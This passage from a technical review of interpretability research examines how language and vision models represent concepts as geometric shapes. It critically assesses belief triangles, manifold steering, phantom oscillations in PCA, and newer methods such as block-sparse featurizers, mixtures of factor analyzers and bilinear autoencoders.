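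Mess3 is still a weak test of the theory, because its beliefs and its next-token probabilities have much the same geometry. A network that stored only its next prediction might have looked similar. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by a bit that shows whether they differ, has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The regression separated these beliefs too, but only when it used the activations of all layers together.

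They did not test whether the networks use the beliefs to make predictions. The theory also does not require the linear form they found, since another researcher hand-built a transformer that solves the two-bit process perfectly without it.

When the data have several hidden parts, a network could track every combination of their states or track each part separately. For five parts with three states each, tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and tracking each part separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) later compared these two predictions, and the trained network converged to the one with 10 dimensions. The result resembles a list of features, except that each item is a triangle instead of a direction.

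### Looking for belief triangles with a dictionary

Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so the theory can't specify which beliefs a real language model should hold. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary to look for candidates. He divided 16,384 atoms from Gemma 2 9B into groups that each lay near a low-dimensional subspace, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and fitted a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent to the result. On a small transformer trained on five known hidden parts, the method recovered all five, with a mean R² of 0.61. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates. The corners of one seemed to stand for first, second and third person.

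Atoms that tile a region can fill out a triangle whether or not the model encodes a belief. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single atom in the group did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed, either near the triangle's corners or in its interior. By the reported figures, none of three groups built from random atoms passed, but one caption mentions a random group that did.

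With only three random groups, this difference could easily be luck. If random groups were as likely to pass as real ones, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real groups about 29 per cent of the time. The test is also too easy because it compares a position in a triangle, which consists of two independent numbers and combines several atoms, with only one atom at a time. The position could beat every single atom even if the atoms were separate features, so comparing it with two or three atoms together would be fairer. In a steering test, the group for grammatical person scored 0.42, but the best random group scored 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than the evidence from artificial data.

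### Steering along a curve

If the model uses the curve, moving an activation along it should change the output more sensibly than moving the activation in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and also used months, letters and ages.

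They labelled each question with its correct answer. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in order. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities in the same way. They then compared distances along the two curves and steered from one answer to another through 50 intermediate points.

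The table shows how well distances between activations predicted distances along the output curve (1 is a perfect correlation) and how far steering moved the outputs off that curve (lower is better).

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
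| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday took the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability often jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to words that were not answers. The geometry of a circle explains this, because a straight path between distant days passes close to the centre. On a circle of radius 1, the path's midpoint is 0.90 from the centre for neighbouring days, but 0.22 for days three apart.

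Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve. The search did not use the activation curve. For weekdays, the activation curve matched the resulting path with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. However, the search was limited to 32 principal components of the space in which they had fitted the activation curve, which makes some resemblance more likely.

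These experiments show that a path through the intermediate answers is better than a shortcut across the middle. Whether the curvature itself helps is less clear. A path of straight segments from Monday's average to Tuesday's, then to Wednesday's, would visit the same answers in the same order, and on the circle it would stay at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre. Neither of the two steering methods in the experiments uses such a path, so the benefit could come entirely from knowing the order of the answers.

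The weekday results also don't show that the model represents anything between the days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the study, describes seven clusters in both the activations and the outputs. The "natural" outputs between them lie on a fitted curve and need not occur in ordinary use. The smooth transitions may depend on the choice of layer 28, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

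The method works beyond single curves. When a prompt contained a random walk over words arranged in a 5 × 5 grid, the researchers fitted a surface to the activations and moved the model's position along one axis of the grid with little effect on its position along the other. In a model that predicts video of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars. The images are better evidence than the numerical scores, because the researchers computed the car's "output" position from the distances between activations, which guaranteed some agreement with the activation curve.

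### Reading a variable that the network does not use

The circle of twelve months in Llama 3.1 8B could easily have led to a wrong explanation. Probes recover it at the starting month's token in every part of the network, so the obvious guess was that the model adds by rotating around the circle. A higher probe score would not have corrected this guess, because the circle is there even though the model does the addition elsewhere.

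A probe can also find a variable that the network no longer uses. The circle at the starting token was still clear at layer 17 and remained in later layers, but by then the model had copied the needed information to the last token. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues found that patching the circle stopped having an effect at about this depth.

Patching catches both errors if researchers do it at the token and layer where the computation takes place, and if the rival accounts predict different outputs. Moving the result of a month question into an addition prompt met this standard, since one account predicted 2 and the other 14. Shuffled labels and held-out data can't replace patching because they only check whether the information is present. The belief triangles have passed those checks much more convincingly than they have passed patching tests.

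*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so the patterns in the computer's memory need not resemble the quantities in the calculation. Trained networks are far less opaque, but the example shows that a system can compute a variable without representing it in any obvious geometry. The first attempt to study line breaks had a milder version of this problem, because its probes assumed the wrong variable, place and shape.

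### Waves and arcs from smooth data

PCA can also produce a curve that reveals very little about the data. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Shinn on *phantom oscillations*, which are wave-like principal components that arise when data vary smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

Suppose, for example, that the activations for successive numbers form a random walk, so that each activation is the previous one plus a random step in thousands of dimensions. If t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, the positions along the principal components are close to cos(πt), cos(2πt), cos(3πt) and so on, up to scale. The components' variances are in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., so the first holds about 61 per cent of the total and the second about 15 per cent. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting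 the second against the first gives a parabola. A researcher would see a smooth arc with all the numbers in order, although every step was random.

For a cyclic concept such as the months, if the similarity between two months' activations depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls with distance, the first two principal components usually trace a circle. The circle then shows only that neighbouring months have similar activations. Methods designed to detect rotation carry a similar risk. Dyer and Kording cite a case in which one of them, jPCA, found rotations in data that had none.

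Shuffling the labels does not catch this error, because a random walk keeps the numbers in order. A better control is to run PCA on random data that are equally smooth and check whether the real plot shows any additional structure. The frequencies can also help. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, with the slower waves holding more variance. It contrasts this with a network trained on nuclear physics data, whose first two components separated even from odd numbers of protons. Smoothness alone would not produce this split, which puts neighbouring numbers on opposite sides.

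By this standard, the fast circles are the best part of the number helix. A period of 2 is as far from smooth as whole numbers allow. The straight line and the circle of period 100 are much closer to what any gradual change would produce, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were cautious about slow waves. Leaving out the line reduced the effect of patching on addition only from 7.21 to 6.83, so the line contributes little beyond the circles. For a slow wave or a simple arc, only an intervention is convincing evidence that the network uses the shape.

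### Simple features take most of the variance

In the earlier example of weekdays and formality, we chose the sizes of the two features, and the large one hid the small one. Lampinen and colleagues describe experiments in which a network developed such a difference in size through training. They trained it to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of bits. One answer was a simple linear function of the bits, and the other was a complicated nonlinear one. The network learned both perfectly, and only a linear classifier was needed to read each answer from its last hidden layer. Yet the feature for the linear answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, while the feature for the nonlinear answer explained only about 5 per cent.

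The leading principal components therefore showed clear groups for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. Representational similarity analysis was equally misleading for comparing networks. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained on the easy question alone, and very different from one trained on the hard question alone. In another comparison, networks trained only on hard questions resembled networks trained on easy questions more than each other.

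The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks usually learn simple features first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers taught the hard feature first. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear function in many ways. To detect whether two bits differ, for example, it can draw its intermediate boundaries in several ways, and no linear map converts one into another. A network may spread the feature over several of these, and two networks may use different ones.

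To catch this error, we have to judge components by their effect on the output instead of their variance. If we rebuilt this network's activations from the first few components alone, it should still answer the easy question but fail the hard one, which would reveal that something was missing. Ablation can then show what a small component does. In number representations, the circles with shorter periods are smaller, so the one for odd and even numbers is the smallest. But when *Arithmetic in the Wild* removed just the two neurons for odd and even sums in Llama 3.1 8B, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

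Variance can still matter to behaviour. In the original report of these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the bias affected which features a model relied on when it later learned a new classification task. The paper also warns that autoencoders may be biased toward high-variance features, as PCA is, so a researcher who switches to a dictionary can still miss a hard feature and needs the same test of what the reconstruction leaves out.

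## Can shapes be found directly, without a list of single features?

A dictionary of single directions tends to break up curved shapes, and averaging the activations for a concept requires a researcher to choose the concept first. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to avoid both problems. Like sparse autoencoders, their models need no labels, but the basic units have several dimensions from the start. The units are small subspaces in one method, regions of activation space in another, and quadratic functions in a third.

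### Blocks instead of atoms

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced the *block-sparse featurizer*, a sparse autoencoder whose directions come in groups of b, called *blocks*. Each block spans a subspace. If D_g is the matrix of directions in block g, and z_g is the list of their b strengths, the rebuilt activation is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² with at most k blocks active. The encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖, where z_g is the list of strengths for block g.

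An ordinary dictionary counts every active atom, which encourages tiling. A block-sparse featurizer counts an active block once, however many of its directions it uses, so splitting up a curve that fits in one block doesn't lower the count. The strengths along those directions can also be negative, so two directions are enough to represent a circle around zero.

If a block represented the days of the week, the length of its contribution would give the intensity and the angle would give the day. The choice of axes inside a block is arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the length nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues apply PCA to a block's contributions to see what it contains.

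They derive the method from the additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose each concept is present with a fixed small probability, and its position, when it is present, is equally likely to be anywhere in a b-dimensional ball. With random noise added, the most probable explanation of an activation is the one that minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where zD is the sum of the blocks' contributions and λ is a constant. The derivation assumes that each concept stays within a flat subspace of b dimensions. It assumes nothing about the concept's shape inside that subspace.

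### Tests on known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested three versions on artificial activations. They placed 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four features. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. Jerpelea and Ananthram independently ran a similar test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) and added a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together.

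| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent features | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, atoms grouped afterwards | Not tested | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Fel and colleagues' comparison put the sparse autoencoder at a disadvantage by allowing it only as many atoms per shape as the shape's subspace has dimensions. A dictionary that tiles a shape needs more. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested it more fairly by grouping the atoms after training, which closed most of the gap when features were independent. Grouping worked less well when features were correlated, because it relies on which atoms are active together. In both studies, the data followed the block-sparse model almost exactly, so the results show what the method can do if its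 assumptions hold.

Even then, a single block nearly always recovered each line, sphere, helix and torus over ten training runs, but other shapes sometimes split between two blocks. The two blocks usually held different directions of the same shape, nearly at right angles, so neither represented the shape properly. Changing the number of blocks did not help. When Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks for data with four features at a time, every feature split. A block-sparse featurizer therefore needs a limit on active blocks that matches the number of concepts present at once, just as an ordinary dictionary needs a matching limit on active features.

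They reduced the splitting with a rule that stops two blocks from being active together if their subspaces overlap too much. On the correlated data, this raised the share of shapes recovered well from 77 to 90 per cent.

The block size caused a different problem, because a block with three dimensions sometimes held as many as three unrelated linear features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, with four rules for choosing which blocks were active, and all four attempts failed. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

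### What blocks find in vision models

Fel and colleagues then trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels. Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so the researchers couldn't choose the block size by reconstruction alone. Instead, they counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy, including the bits for the dictionary and the remaining error.

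Blocks save bits because a message has to list fewer blocks than single directions. Listing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, listing the same 48 directions one by one out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. At an accuracy sufficient for classifying images, the version with perpendicular directions in each block needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. The version with the fewest constraints did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is a single direction. Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular size.

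They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each one used. The average *stable rank*, a measure that gives little weight to weaker directions, levelled off at about three. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a Goodfire post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, concludes that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions. This conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. By another measure, which gives weaker directions more weight, blocks in two of the three versions used about 10 of their 16 dimensions. A block can also use three dimensions because it holds three separate features rather than one three-dimensional concept.

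For each of 1,000 image classes, the best single block detected the class better than the best single atom did. This comparison favors blocks, because the researchers used labels to fit a direction within each block, while an atom has no direction left to fit. Blocks also marked more coherent areas of an image, which is a less biased result. With 64 active at a time, activation maps were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions.

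The clearest example comes from the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Individual neurons and atoms respond to a narrow range of orientations, but one block was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole range as a connected loop. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, waves that repeated once, twice and three times accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the block's variance, respectively. Fel and colleagues call the faster waves a discovery about the network. Their control replaced everything except the slowest wave with random noise, and each faster wave then accounted for only 0.04 per cent.

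The control rules out noise as an explanation, but not smoothness. As with phantom oscillations, a random but equally smooth loop would have been a better comparison, because it would also have most of its variance in the slowest waves.

Fel and colleagues also rendered 12 objects under a moving sun and searched for blocks that followed the lighting. The length of one block tracked brightness on all 12 objects, and another block tracked shadows. They expect a sparse autoencoder to split lighting over many atoms, but they report no test of this on these images. Because length is a single number, one atom might have tracked brightness too.

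For steering, they asked the image generator SDXL for a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee and set the matching block to different positions that real activations occupy. The generator produced differently twisted pretzels and differently shaped hats, so positions within a block do affect the output. But the evidence is a set of example images, with no score to compare with steering by single atoms. When Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from DINOv3 and another vision model, CLIP, they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect.

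None of these experiments used a language model. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor match for language if applied directly, and the Goodfire post calls it "unlikely to be the right prior everywhere". Others have tried related methods, including SMixAE, on language models. When Fel and colleagues changed SMixAE to allow negative strengths and select blocks by length, its score on their artificial data rose from 0.71 to 0.85.

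### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, worked on language models from the start. They used a *mixture of factor analyzers*, an older statistical method that divides activation space into regions. Each region c has a centre μ_c and a matrix W_c containing a few directions of its own. The model describes an activation in that region as

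x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

where z gives the activation's position relative to the centre. A sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary everywhere, while here the available directions depend on the region. For example, one region in Llama 3.1 8B covered film and television genres. Moving an activation towards its centre promoted words such as "thriller" and "comedy", and moving along one of its directions promoted "fantasy" and "adventure".

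The researchers had to choose the number of regions and the number of directions per region in advance. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, always with 10 directions in each. They placed the initial centres by clustering, then adjusted the centres and directions together to make 100 million activations as probable as possible.

To test whether the model uses these parts, a benchmark swaps selected parts of an activation and checks whether only the intended variable changes. Three of its four tasks concern facts about a place, and the fourth concerns which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes distributed alignment search, which trains on labelled examples, as a demanding comparison.

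| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of factor analyzers | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
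| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder on every task. Some of the advantage may come from training, because Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixture on the benchmark's training examples and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's publication. In Gemma, the centres alone did as well as the full mixture on facts about places. On multiple choice, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 per cent without the local directions, so those directions carried information the model used.

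Moving activations towards a centre also steered the models better than adding an atom in most settings. The median score was about twice as high in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, though one layer of Llama was an exception. Mentioning the concept in the prompt still worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

Shafran and colleagues judged 96 per cent of the mixture's decomposition interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29 per cent for sparse autoencoders. But they used different standards for the two. An autoencoder's atom counted if its published description fitted the context, while a position within one of the mixture's regions counted if people saw something in common among the nearest activations.

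A single shape can be split among several regions, just as it can be split among several atoms. One group of neighbouring regions covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. When a language model compared regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61 per cent of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20 per cent with all three. A researcher who wants the whole shape of emotions still has to join the regions.

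The method also assumes that each activation comes from one region, so, like SpaDE, it handles concepts that add together poorly. On Fel and colleagues' sums of four features, the mixture scored only 0.38. When they added several subspaces together instead of choosing one, the score rose to 0.88, so the subspaces were better than the first score suggests.

### Quadratic features

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced the atom's linear measurement with a product of two. Each basic unit computes

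f(x) = (l · x)(r · x)

where l and r are learned directions. Sums of such units are quadratic functions of the activation, and they can pick out regions that no single atom can.

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle centred on zero, in a plane with perpendicular axes u and v, the function (u · x)² + (v · x)² gives the squared distance from the centre within that plane, so it is equally high for every day. A linear atom cannot do this. If the days are evenly spaced, their positions add up to zero, so no direction has a positive inner product with all of them. In a real model, though, the days may also share a separate direction that an atom could detect. This quadratic function is also the squared length of a block with directions u and v, so the two methods can detect a circle in the same way. A quadratic function can also subtract. For example, (u · x)² − (v · x)² is high when u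 is strongly present and v is not.

A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the table of products between every pair of coordinates instead of the activation itself. For 4,096 coordinates, this table has almost 17 million entries. Dooms and Gauderis avoid building it by writing the squared error as

error = fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴, where Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ · lⱼ)(rᵢ · rⱼ)

Here f lists the values of all the units. K depends only on the learned directions, so researchers can compare units without processing any text. They can also use a unit's weights to find the subspace it responds to, but they still have to project activations onto that subspace to see a shape. Using such projections, Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different uses of "new", in work they call an initial step.

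A method that reconstructs products cannot distinguish an activation from its exact opposite, because both give the same table. This is convenient if both ends of a line represent one concept. But Bal's small network stored two different features in opposite directions, and a squared measurement along their line would merge them.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further on language models. Each unit combines several squared measurements from a shared set of directions, with a penalty on the number it combines. Researchers must still set the number of units and use only quadratic functions, but units can now differ in dimension, which the mixed block sizes failed to achieve.

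Dooms and colleagues report that these combined units reduced reconstruction error, and they offer an online viewer of shapes in Qwen 3.5. They found that autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recovered the same subspace but different units. This gives some reason to trust the subspace, but less reason to trust any particular list of units. Neither result shows that the language model uses the shapes.

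They also prove that quadratic units are far more selective than linear ones on random activations of length 1. In 1,024 dimensions with a threshold of 0.5, they put the quadratic unit's activation rate at about 10⁻⁵⁶ times the linear unit's. But they apply the same threshold to w · x and to its square, and the square exceeds 0.5 only when w · x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the linear unit's threshold were 0.71, the quadratic unit would be active exactly twice as often as the linear one.

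### Do these methods settle the question of order?

The three methods differ in what researchers must decide beforehand and in how strong the evidence is.

| | Block-sparse featurizer | Mixture of factor analyzers | Bilinear autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Subspace | Region with its own directions | Quadratic function |
| Fixed in advance | Number and size of blocks, and usually how many are active | Number of regions and directions per region | Number of units and the quadratic form |
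| Main evidence | Artificial shapes, vision models, example images from steering | Intervention benchmark and steering scores | Reconstruction error and plots |
| Language models | Not in the main study | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B | Several, including Qwen 3.5 |

Bhalla and colleagues argue that geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability. If they are right, there might be no need to ask whether features or geometry should come first. Fel and colleagues divide the problem into identifying which concepts are present and locating the activation within each one, and a block-sparse featurizer does both in a single pass. In InceptionV1, researchers did not have to list separate curve detectors and then group them, or choose orientation as a variable before training. They did use images of known orientation to study the block.

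On the other reading, these methods still find features first, but larger ones. A trained block-sparse featurizer returns a list of blocks, and the researchers then look for shapes with PCA. For SDXL, they also had to fit a grid to the points inside a block before steering along its shape.

The objective supports the second reading, because it does not depend on the shape inside a block. The four corners from the earlier example fit a two-dimensional block equally well whether they represent the seasons or two independent yes-or-no features. A block would also hold a continuous ring of days as easily as Gupta and colleagues' seven separate spokes. Bilinear autoencoders have the same limitation, since the quadratic function for the circle of days gives the same value everywhere on the ring, including the gaps between days. Finding the right subspace therefore does not show whether it contains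 one feature or several, or whether the model uses the points in between. The statistical indices that Engels and colleagues applied to clusters of atoms would be just as useful for blocks.

The geometry between units also still needs to be studied. Two blocks may hold parts of one shape, and several regions may cover one concept. Even if every block held exactly one concept, a list of blocks would not show how their subspaces overlap.

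Mixtures of factor analyzers are closer to the geometry-first order, because they first find where activations cluster, and researchers name the regions later. But they too produce a list of pieces that researchers have to interpret and sometimes join. When blocks work, they can remove the separate step of grouping atoms, where correlated features caused trouble for sparse autoencoders. A good test would be to train a block-sparse featurizer on Llama 3.1 8B and look for the weekdays and the character count. Researchers have already intervened on both in that model, so they could check whether each is in a single block and whether moving within the block changes the output as expected.
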